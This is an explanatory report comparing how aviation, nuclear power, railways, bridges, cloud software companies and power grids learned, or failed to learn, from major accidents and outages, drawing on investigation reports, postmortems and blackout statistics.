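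Flight recorders also provide evidence that doesn't depend on people reporting problems. Airlines search the data from routine flights for warning signs, such as approaching the runway too fast. Since 2007 an FAA programme has pooled this data from many airlines, which can reveal patterns too rare for one airline to notice. A joint government and industry team uses accident and flight data to choose the fixes likely to save the most lives. The team reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. No American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, excluding crashes of small commuter planes.

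Airlines worldwide had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. The most recent year was worse than the 2021–25 average, with eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or one for every 4.8 million. Fatal accidents are so few that one or two more can noticeably change a year's rate.

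This record supports the idea that crashes lead to fixes, but better engines, simulators and warning devices also made flying safer, and airlines adopted many of them without waiting for a disaster. Investigation is less complete than aviation's reputation suggests. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest share, 19%, and the highest accident rate. But completing reports is not enough to make flying safe, since Russia and its neighbours had the highest share, 81%, and an accident rate about twelve times that of North Asia, where the share was 67%.

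### How many recommendations take effect

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations for all kinds of transport and closed more than 13,000, of which recipients carried out 82%. That rate has barely changed in decades; NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. However, the rate is probably cumulative since 1967, which would hide a recent improvement or decline. It also excludes recommendations that are still open, some of them for many years.

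Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed all 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019.

| Status in January 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with action the NTSB accepted | 80 | 43% |
| Closed, with action the NTSB found unacceptable | 29 | 16% |
| Closed for other reasons | 9 | 5% |
| Open, with an acceptable response so far | 55 | 29% |
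| Open, with an unacceptable response | 14 | 7% |

More than five years after the NTSB issued these recommendations, recipients had completed fewer than half to its satisfaction. If they complete all 55 that are on course, the share will reach 72%. That would be high for advice that nobody has to follow, although the NTSB decides what counts as acceptable.

The speed of regulatory response varied widely. Roggow notes that the FAA took three days to ban open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not release quickly. But it had still not agreed to require flight data recorders on charter aircraft, although the NTSB had repeated that recommendation five times. The ban stopped a particular practice, whereas a recorder rule would require operators to buy and maintain equipment on many aircraft.

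### The 737 MAX and the collision near Washington

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Within ten days the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for responding to this fault. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for a similar reason, killing 157 people.

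Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash, and the FAA required software that compares two sensors. Investigators had identified the danger after the first crash, but the software fix was not ready in time to prevent the second.

The new software did not address problems in Boeing's factory or in the FAA's oversight of it. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a version of the MAX, shortly after take-off. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. It blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and found that the FAA had failed to make the company correct repeated problems with its procedure for removing parts. The flawed software and the missing bolts were different failures, but weak oversight of Boeing contributed to both.

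The collision near Washington shows that collecting reports of close calls is not enough either. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing 67 people. The NTSB soon found records of 85 encounters there from October 2021 to December 2024 in which a helicopter and a commercial plane came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. According to FedScoop, the NTSB concluded that the FAA's air traffic organization had been aware of the collision risk and had several opportunities to identify it. Poor information-sharing between the FAA and the Defense Department also contributed.

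The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route in March 2025, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, but the broader fixes took longer. In July 2026, six months after the NTSB's final report made 50 recommendations, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" (WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026)). One recommendation would require equipment that receives position signals from nearby aircraft. In simulations it could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, but the House and Senate had not yet reconciled their separate bills.

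After earlier midair collisions, the NTSB had asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to use those accidents in training controllers. Roggow found that the NTSB was satisfied with the companies' responses but not the FAA's. No one can say whether such training would have prevented the 2025 collision.

### What nuclear operators built after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where the operators made the same mistake but recognized the leak in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

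By the end of 1979, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and spread such warnings. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. It rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the ratings with the heads of the other companies, which embarrasses those with poor results. The industry's mutual insurer also charges less for plants with good ratings, so a poorly run plant costs its owner money even before anything goes wrong.

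Owners also have good reason to care about safety at one another's plants. Federal law requires all of them to contribute if claims from an accident exceed the insurance of the plant involved, and another serious accident could turn the public against nuclear power.

By the industry's own count, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980. By 2000 a typical reactor had none. INPO is one plausible reason, but there are at least three others:

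- **Regulation.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on training and control rooms after 1979 and stationed more inspectors at plants.
- **Experience.** Many reactors were new in the 1970s and 1980s, and new reactors tend to shut down more often.
- **Money.** A reactor that is shut down earns nothing. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that output rose by about 10% when reactors moved into competitive markets under fewer owners, mainly because of fewer and shorter outages.

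The third reason cannot explain most of the improvement, because the largest drop in shutdowns came before those sales began in the late 1990s. INPO's effect is harder to separate from the effects of regulation and experience, because every American nuclear operator joined at about the same time, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison.

Shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety. An automatic shutdown is a protective system working as intended, and a plant can run for months while a serious fault develops. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a liner less than half an inch thick. Neither INPO's reviewers nor government inspectors had caught it.

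### Fifty-one years to stop trains automatically

In August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB then began urging railways to install systems that stop a train when its driver does not. The modern version, positive train control, uses an onboard computer that tracks the train's position and receives signals and speed limits by radio. The computer calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond in time.

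For almost four decades, federal regulators did not require train control across the rail network. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Within five weeks, a new law required train control on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals. A rail safety bill was already before Congress, so the crash sped up an existing proposal, as the 2003 blackout had done for electricity standards.

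The original deadline was the end of 2015. Congress extended it to 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. In December 2017, a passenger train in Washington State took a curve far too fast and derailed, killing three people. The NTSB found that train control would have prevented the crash. Railways finished installing the system on about 57,500 miles of track in December 2020, so it cannot pass the ten-year test before 2030.

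It is less clear that the delay was a mistake. The NTSB counted 154 accidents since 1969 that train control could have prevented, with more than 300 deaths, or about six a year. At $6.5 million per life, the value used in the study of coal mines, preventing all of these deaths would be worth about $40 million a year. The system cost more than $10 billion. Including the thousands of injuries and the damaged trains narrows the gap, but the government's analysis still put the costs at about 20 times the safety benefits. Railways and regulators may have understood the lesson but thought the money would save more lives elsewhere.

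### Inspecting bridges for the wrong danger

On December 15, 1967, the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed during the evening rush hour, killing 46 people. A small crack had broken one steel bar, and no other part of the bridge could take over its load. Congress ordered national inspection standards in 1968, and regular inspections, usually every two years, have continued since the early 1970s, which easily meets the ten-year test.

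Later bridge collapses exposed what the inspections missed. After a Connecticut bridge fell in 1983, inspectors began looking more closely at parts whose failure would bring down a whole span. After floodwater undermined a New York bridge in 1987, they paid more attention to foundations. But the defects inspectors find are not always repaired. Inspectors reported corrosion on Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge for years, and the city did not make the repairs they recommended before the bridge collapsed in 2022.

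Ships are a danger that an ordinary inspection does not measure. In 1980 a freighter hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and brought down 1,200 feet of it, killing 35 people (AASHTO Journal's *NTSB Urges Risk Assessments for 68 U.S. Bridges*). In 1991 the association of state highway officials published a method for estimating the yearly chance that a ship will destroy a bridge. In simplified form, engineers multiply

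ships per year × chance that a ship goes off course × chance that it then hits the bridge × chance that the bridge collapses.

They also adjust for any barriers. For the most important bridges, the result should not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year.

The association recommended the assessment for existing bridges in 1991 and again in 2009. But according to NTSB (2025), the federal government has required protection against ship collisions only for new bridges, and only since 1994. Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in 1977, and its owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, never did the assessment.

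On March 26, 2024, the containership *Dali* lost power because of a loose wire and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. The NTSB later calculated that the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship strike was roughly 1 in 350 a year, almost 30 times the limit. If the risk had been that high throughout the bridge's 47 years, the total chance of a collapse would have been about 13%. The true figure is probably lower because ships used to be smaller. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (NTSB, 2025) lists an earlier strike by another containership, the *Blue Nagoya*.

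Homendy said the risk was something Maryland "could have known and should have known," Construction Dive reported. The authority replied that the federal government had approved the bridge and that it was already evaluating the nearby Chesapeake Bay Bridge, according to CBS News' *MDTA missed critical Key Bridge vulnerability assessment prior to collapse, NTSB says*. Both statements can be true, because the bridge met the rules for its age and those rules did not require anyone to recalculate the risk as ships grew. The relay setting at Niagara became dangerous in the same way before the 1965 blackout.

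In March 2025 the NTSB named 68 other old bridges, in 19 states, that had no current assessment, and urged their owners to assess them. At least one, Michigan's Mackinac Bridge, is below the threshold risk of collapse, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026). But a Coast Guard review found that larger ships are increasing the risks to ports, Schuler reported in September 2026 in *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*.

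### What goes with a lasting fix

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Railways | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigator | The NTSB | No separate board; the regulator and INPO investigate | The NTSB | The NTSB, for major collapses |
| Binding force | Strong: planes that miss a deadline may not fly | Strong: the regulator can close a plant, and poor ratings raise premiums | Train control voluntary on most lines until 2008 | Inspections compulsory; ship assessments voluntary for old bridges |
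| Who pays | Airlines and manufacturers | Plant owners and their customers | Railways, with public money for commuter lines | Taxpayers and drivers who pay tolls |
| Pace of technical change | Slow for aircraft, faster for their software | Slow | Slow | Slow for bridges, faster for ships |
| Comparable events | About 50 accidents a year worldwide, and many more close calls | One major accident, but hundreds of unplanned shutdowns in 1980 | About three preventable accidents a year | A few collapses from ship or barge strikes since 1980 |

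Independent investigation does not explain why the sectors differ. The NTSB covers aviation, railways and bridges, with very different results, while nuclear plants improved without a separate investigation board. Independent investigators may still report more honestly, but someone else has to act on their findings.

Binding requirements are a better explanation of the record, especially when delay costs the owner money. Airlines lose revenue when a plane is grounded, and nuclear owners pay more for insurance after a poor rating. Railways installed train control across the network only after a law required it. The portable equipment that the American nuclear industry added after Fukushima also followed a federal order.

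Frequent minor events probably help as well. Airlines and nuclear operators can study many close calls and shutdowns, and can see within a few years whether a fix is working. A bridge owner may never see a serious ship strike. Grid operators can study plenty of small line failures, but few freezes like the one in Texas in 2021.

Four sectors are too few to show which of these features causes lasting fixes. Even if each of the five features in the table were just yes or no, there would be 32 combinations, and four sectors can cover at most four of them. The favourable features also tend to occur together. Aviation has strong rules, many comparable events and customers who would stop flying if crashes were common, and any of these could explain its record. Success is also measured differently in each sector, from deaths per flight to years spent installing one system. Since all four sectors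 change slowly, they provide little evidence about technology that changes within months.

Comparisons within one sector are more informative. After the Sunshine Skyway collapse, new and old bridges shared an investigator, an assessment method and often owners. Protection against ships became compulsory for new bridges, while dozens of old ones still had no current assessment more than 30 years later. The rule is the obvious explanation for the difference, though cost may also have mattered, because protection is usually cheaper to include in the original design than to add later.

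## Why large software and cloud outages recur despite public postmortems

Software companies can learn from a failure and fix its cause much faster than railways or power companies can. They often publish a postmortem within days, usually control and pay for the fixes to their own systems, and can send corrected software to every machine in minutes. Large outages still recur, sometimes at companies that have already described the same weakness in public. These companies usually fixed the specific fault, but the same type of failure returned through another kind of change that the fix did not cover.

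### Four recurring patterns

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), by Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues, used news stories and public postmortems to study 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015. Among the causes that companies disclosed, upgrades were the most common at 16%, just ahead of network problems and bugs at 15% each. The services had plenty of spare equipment, but the steps for detecting a failure and switching to the spare often failed too. These figures are now old, and they cover only outages big enough to be written about.

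Four patterns explain many of the large outages since then, and a single outage can combine several of them.

The simplest recurring failure is a faulty change sent everywhere at once. Most large companies release new versions of their programs in stages. If the first stage covers 1% of the machines and monitoring catches the fault there, the outage is about a hundredth of the size. But settings, security rules and data files often go out through a faster process, because engineers consider them less risky or need them in place before an attacker strikes.

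Other outages begin when a new load or an unusual event triggers a dormant bug. In October 2026 a cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres. Misconfigured control logic then delayed the return of power, and services had problems for about six hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). The misconfiguration had done no harm while the main supply worked.

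Recovery tools can also depend on the system that has failed. When Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centres from the internet in October 2021, its engineers lost many of the internal tools they needed to restore the connection, and the outage lasted about six hours. A recovery system can even cause an outage. On November 13, 2026, services at the disaster recovery site of Workday, a payroll software company, unexpectedly wrote to the company's live databases and left the data inconsistent (Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*).

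The fourth pattern is metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone because its own response keeps adding work. Nathan Bronson and colleagues described the mechanism in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and customers send 800. If a customer's program gets no answer within a few seconds, it tries again, up to two more times. A brief network fault then creates a queue so long that every request waits past its limit. The server spends all its time on requests whose senders have given up, so every program makes all three attempts, and the load becomes

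800 × 3 = 2,400 requests a second.

The network fault is over, but the server is still overloaded and nobody gets an answer in time. To clear the queue, operators have to stop the retries or cut demand below about 333 requests a second, far less than the server handled easily before the fault. They often cut demand by turning some customers away, the software equivalent of load shedding.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), by Lexiang Huang and colleagues, examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations and found that retries helped sustain more than half of them. The researchers selected only metastable failures, so this sample can't be used to estimate how common they are. The paper's data on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, are a better guide. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages there over a decade.

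### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a model to estimate how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of about 60 traits. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to all its machines.

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds a file for the company's bot product began to return duplicate rows. The file grew past 200 entries, the most that the software could accept. The software crashed instead of ignoring the file, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), wrote in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Outside monitoring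 by ThousandEyes (2025) also found that requests failed when the bot product tried to evaluate them.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but this gave no protection because the file that depended on it still went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout also made the failure harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the query that generated the file ran on either an updated or an old part of the database, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack.

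Two more of the patterns made the outage worse. Many customers could not log in to the dashboard where they change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed. After engineers restored the file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard for most of an hour.

Prince promised several fixes, including stricter checks on internally generated files and more global switches for turning off a faulty feature. Seventeen days later, an existing switch of that kind set off another outage. Cloudflare was raising a size limit, in stages, to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so engineers turned the tool off through a settings system that reaches every server within seconds. That instruction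 triggered a bug in older code that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

After the November outage, Cloudflare told customers it would stop single updates from causing such widespread damage. It had not finished this work by the second outage, on December 5, though it believed the work would have helped. Seventeen days is very little time to rebuild how a global network receives its settings, so the second outage alone does not show that Cloudflare neglected the lesson.

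On July 2, 2019, Cloudflare sent a faulty firewall rule to its whole network at once, which overloaded its servers and disrupted websites for 27 minutes. In the postmortem, John Graham-Cumming, then its chief technology officer, promised staged rollouts for such rules. The fix covered only that kind of change. Six years later, the company was still sending the bot file and its global settings everywhere at once.

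### What Cloudflare changed, and what has failed since

In December 2025, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) promised staged rollouts for all settings changes, safer behaviour when a part fails, and better emergency access by the end of March 2026. On May 1, about a month late, *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the programme was complete.

Cloudflare's main addition is a tool that can package any kind of settings change, release it gradually and reverse it automatically if monitoring detects trouble. If a machine receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare also created backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April. AI reviewers now check all code against a list of engineering rules, some of which come from past incidents. This should slow organizational forgetting, because applying the rules no longer depends on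 engineers who remember the outage.

The process took less than six months, whereas American power plants may still be installing freeze protection 18 years after the 2011 report. The new tool works for any settings change, so it also addressed this class of failure. But Cloudflare says only that its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", and no outside inspector has checked the work.

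Cloudflare had two notable failures while the programme was under way. On January 22, 2026, an automation error at its Miami data centre caused a router to announce some internet routes it should have kept private (Cloudflare). In February, a cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block of internet addresses that customers had brought to the network. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it, and the disruption lasted six hours. This failure was smaller than the one in November, but it also involved code that relied on its input always being valid, a weakness Cloudflare later identified in both 2025 outages.

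Nothing comparable to the November outage appears to have happened since the programme ended. The February failure is Cloudflare's only entry in Haranas's list of the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026. In late November customers had trouble with the dashboard and API, but cached files and security features kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). A day earlier, some firewall changes had reached the network late, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident* (2026).

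Seven months is too short to judge the fix. By Prince's account, Cloudflare had gone more than six years before November 2025 without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, even though the weakness was there the whole time. A record of faulty changes that the new tool caught early, the software equivalent of near misses, would be better evidence.

### AWS in Virginia

AWS divides its cloud into regions that are supposed to fail separately. Its oldest region, in northern Virginia, has had several major outages since 2011, and AWS has published detailed postmortems of them. The table shows five of these outages.

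| Date | Trigger | What made it spread or last |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | A mistaken network change sent storage traffic over a low-capacity network | Servers that lost touch with their backup copies all searched for space to make new ones |
| February 2017 | A mistyped command shut down too many storage servers | Large subsystems had not fully restarted in years, and the status page relied on the same storage |
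| November 2020 | Added servers pushed existing ones past an operating system limit | Servers could restart only gradually |
| December 2021 | An automatic increase in capacity set off a surge of connections | Retries kept the network congested, and engineers lost monitoring data |
| October 2025 | Two copies of an automated program interfered and erased a database's network address | The system that manages servers built up a backlog it could not clear |

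No trigger appears twice, which suggests that AWS is good at removing specific faults. But in 2011, 2021 and 2025, the overload continued after its trigger had ended. Preventing this kind of failure is much harder, because any two services that depend on each other can produce it, and AWS keeps adding services. The division into regions limited the damage, since most customers in other regions kept running. But many companies run everything in Virginia, and some AWS services in other regions also depend on Virginia.

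### CrowdStrike and Optus

Companies can also fail to learn from one another's postmortems. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers' Windows computers. The file made CrowdStrike's security program try to read a 21st value when the program had only 20. The program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed, often again when it restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

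CrowdStrike had rolled out updates to its program in stages, but not updates to its data files. It published this finding in 2024, more than a year before a bot file exposed the same gap at Cloudflare. Nobody had required Cloudflare to act on another company's findings.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them. Microsoft began requiring its security partners to release updates gradually, and Windows can now download a repair to a computer that fails to start. Microsoft has also been developing a way for security products to run outside the kernel. That would address this kind of failure more directly, because a faulty product could crash without crashing the whole computer.

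Emergency calls failed twice within two years at Optus, an Australian phone company. On November 8, 2023, about 90 of its routers disconnected themselves after a surge of routing information exceeded their safety limits. About 10 million customers lost service, and more than 2,000 people could not reach the emergency number. A government review the next April made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all.

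On September 18, 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls for about 13 hours, and authorities linked the failure to at least two deaths. Ordinary calls still worked, so the company's monitoring did not detect the problem. The trigger differed from that of Optus's 2023 outage, but a backup failed both times. A phone that cannot make an emergency call on its own network should switch to a rival's, and some phones did not switch because Optus's towers were still transmitting. The 2024 review of the first outage had recommended an official to oversee the emergency call system, but Parliament gave that official legal powers only after the second.

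### Microsoft 365, November 12, 2026

A Microsoft outage affected email, Teams and dozens of the company's other services for more than 24 hours. According to Haranas, Microsoft blamed a recent server update, a hidden bug that overwhelmed the servers, and reduced capacity from an unrelated problem. This fits the pattern of a dormant bug, which can be harmless while there is spare capacity but cause an outage when capacity falls. Fixing the bug would prevent a repeat of this outage, but another hidden bug could have the same effect the next time capacity is short.

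A Microsoft executive published a shortened account of the causes, but the full report seemed to be available only to customers. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, listed nine outages from November 12 to 17, 2026. By November 18 he had found little or nothing about the underlying fault at Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Marriott. Some of these companies may publish more later, but until they explain what went wrong, other operators cannot learn from these outages.

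### The air traffic network in 2009 and 2026

The US air traffic network failed the day after Microsoft 365 did. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network for the FAA, was replacing copper lines with optical fibre and had installed a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network was soon carrying about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. This overwhelmed older equipment, and radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the FAA halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Scribner (2026) reported in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

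Those involved give different explanations. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install the router on October 21. On November 13 a technician, unaware of a flaw in the fibre line, "ultimately forced it through", and the router flooded the network over a backup copper line (Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026)). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the way L3Harris had configured the router (ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026)). L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and the manufacturer said its device had worked as the installer configured it.

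These accounts may be partly compatible, because a flawed line could have exposed an incompatibility that usually did no harm. That would also help explain why 68 earlier projects with the same router had not revealed the problem. Funk (2026) reported that number in *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* and noted the resemblance to an outage in 2009.

The two failures closely resemble each other. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2010) investigated the earlier one, whose contractor was then called Harris.

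| | November 19, 2009 | November 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work under way | Moving flight data from an older network to fibre | Replacing copper lines with fibre |
| Trigger | A replacement router in Los Angeles lacked an instruction limiting its routes | A new router in Arkansas, for disputed reasons |
| How it spread | Traffic from across the network went through Los Angeles and overloaded the link to Salt Lake City | A flood of connection attempts overwhelmed older equipment |
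| Why it lasted | An error had silenced the overload alarms for every router | Duffy says L3Harris did not monitor the network well enough |
| Effect | 820 delayed flights; radar and radio kept working | About 12,462 cancellations, not all directly caused by the halt; radar and radio unstable |
| Immediate fix | Removed the temporary routers between the networks and repaired the alarm | Disabled a function on more than 60 similar routers and paused installations |

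The inspector general concluded in 2010 that the events of 2009 could not recur in the same form because the temporary routers were gone. He also warned that critical outages remained possible as the FAA moved more services to the new network. After the 2026 failure, Duffy told senators that "this particular incident will not happen again." He may well be right, but the 2010 fixes did not eliminate the broader risk that a fault from a router installation could spread nationwide before anyone located it.

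Oversight also remained a weakness. In 2008, a year before the first outage, the inspector general recommended tighter control of the contractor's equipment settings, and in 2010 called the FAA's oversight reactive. In December 2026 Duffy said the FAA had to oversee its contractors more strictly. The FAA had also accepted an independent panel's recommendations for automated tools to change router settings and a complete view of the network, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA accepts FTI outage review panel recommendations* (2010), but it is unclear how much of that work was still in use 16 years later.

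However, the two outages were 17 years apart, and L3Harris says it has upgraded thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. The changes made after 2009 may have prevented failures that nobody heard about. A lasting repair for the 2026 outage depends on new software that L3Harris has requested from the router's manufacturer. L3Harris had not reported receiving it by December 2, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

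### More traffic and more headlines

Outages can keep making headlines even as reliability improves for each user, because online services carry far more traffic than they used to. Suppose a service with 100 million users is down for 10 hours in one year, and a decade later it has a billion users and is down for 4 hours. Each user loses 60% less time, but the total rises from 1 billion to 4 billion user-hours, and news coverage tends to increase with the total.

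Some evidence supports this view. Cloudflare's three-hour outage in November 2025 amounts to roughly 0.006% of the six years before it, although smaller outages add to that. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, the share of operators reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 78% in 2020 to 53% in 2024. These figures are self-reported and mostly concern physical sites, so they are weaker evidence about software. In the institute's 2026 survey, 57% of respondents said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, but that figure doesn't show whether major outages are becoming more or less frequent.

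An improvement in average reliability would support the weak form of the claim about disasters, since some of the improvement probably comes from fixes made after outages. It would not explain why Cloudflare promised to roll out some changes in stages but kept sending others everywhere at once for another six years, or why the FAA's contractor again took hours to find a faulty router.

Average downtime also doesn't show how many services fail at the same time. If a hundred shops run their own computers and each is down for ten hours a year at different times, customers can nearly always buy from another shop. If all hundred move to one cloud provider that is down for four hours a year, each shop has less downtime, but customers can't buy from any of them during those four hours.

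## Whether large blackouts have become rarer

If blackouts reliably led to lasting fixes and the strain on the grid stayed the same, large blackouts should become rarer over the decades. North American records show no such decline, but large blackouts are so infrequent and vary so much in size that a real improvement could go unnoticed for a long time.

### The record from 1984 to 2006

In *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), Hines, Apt and Talukdar counted blackouts over 23 years, using 933 reports that power companies had filed with NERC. Several companies sometimes reported the same event, with six reports for the 2003 blackout, and combining these duplicates left 856 events. The researchers then removed 102 events in which operators had only lowered the voltage or asked customers to use less power, and 207 with no recorded size, which left 547 blackouts.

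The researchers concentrated on large blackouts, mainly those of at least 300 megawatts, because companies reported smaller ones haphazardly. When a report gave the number of customers but not the megawatts, they estimated about one megawatt for every 300 customers.

They also adjusted for growth, since 300 megawatts was a larger share of the country's demand in 1984 than in 2006. They multiplied each blackout's size by

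demand in 2000 / demand in the year of the blackout.

A 300-megawatt blackout in 1984 therefore counts as 498 megawatts, and one in 2006 as 279. This adjustment moves some older blackouts above the threshold and some recent ones below it, which makes a decline easier to find. After these steps, 317 blackouts reached 300 megawatts.

| Blackouts counted, after adjusting for growth | Median per year, 1984–95 | Median per year, 1996–2006 | Chance of so strong a trend by luck |
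|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW or more | 11 | 17 | 0.1% |
| 300 MW or more, without hurricanes, ice storms and other natural disasters | 9 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 500 MW or more | 8 | 12 | 1.5% |

Every count rose. Two earlier studies, by Amin and by Simonoff and colleagues, had also reported an increase. Hines and colleagues concluded only that large blackouts had not become less frequent, because companies may have become more diligent about reporting them. (One sentence in the working paper says that no significant increase is apparent, which contradicts the paper's own table and is probably a slip for "decrease".)

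### Flaws in the records

Reporting blackouts to NERC was largely voluntary until 2007, but companies also had to report large ones to the Department of Energy, whose records provide a partial check on NERC's. The department recorded 148 blackouts of at least 300 megawatts for 2000–2006. NERC's records lacked 19 of them, 16 of which were caused by storms that affected one company's local lines. Records for most of 1998 are missing, so the researchers excluded that year when they tested for a trend.

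Hines later published two corrections, neither of which affects the finding about frequency. A graph comparing the size and duration of blackouts had an axis labelled in megawatts that should have been labelled in customers. The table of the largest blackouts also omitted the 1998 ice storm, because NERC's records didn't include its size.

Some of the recorded sizes are badly wrong. The same table lists the western blackout of August 10, 1996, at 12,500 megawatts, but the investigators of the 2003 blackout reported 28,000 for it. This error matters little for counts of blackouts above 300 megawatts, but a good deal for estimates of how common the largest ones are.

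Even so, the study is strong evidence against a dramatic improvement. The number of large blackouts in the records rose from 11 a year to 17. If the true number had instead halved to between 5 and 6, reporting would have had to become about three times as complete, which is hard to believe for events that black out whole cities.

The data end in 2006, the year before reliability standards became mandatory, so the study covers only years when the rules were voluntary. It also can't show what would have happened without any hardening. Companies were sending more power over the same lines by the late 1990s, so their fixes may have prevented a larger increase in blackouts.

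### A few blackouts do much of the damage

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, which means that very large blackouts are rare but common enough to account for much of the total harm. Above some minimum size *m*, the chance that a blackout exceeds size *x* is roughly

(*m*/*x*)^α,

where α measures how quickly large blackouts become rarer. If α is 1, a blackout twice as large is half as likely. Of all blackouts above 1,000 megawatts, half would exceed 2,000 and a tenth would exceed 10,000. If the chance fell exponentially instead, and half still exceeded 2,000, only about 1 in 500 would exceed 10,000.

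In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed nearly the same records but corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts. They estimated α at 0.98 for the western grid and 0.82 for the eastern, though the formula fits the eastern data poorly. For the whole continent they estimated 1.16, close to the 1.2 that Hines and colleagues had found.

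Small differences in α greatly change the estimated size of the largest blackouts. With α at 1.2, Hines and colleagues calculated that the largest blackout expected in a century would cut off 186,000 megawatts, about three times as much as in 2003. With α at 1.15, it would cut off 233,000. These estimates extend the formula far beyond anything in the records, so they are less useful for predicting the size of the next record blackout than for showing how little is known about the largest ones.

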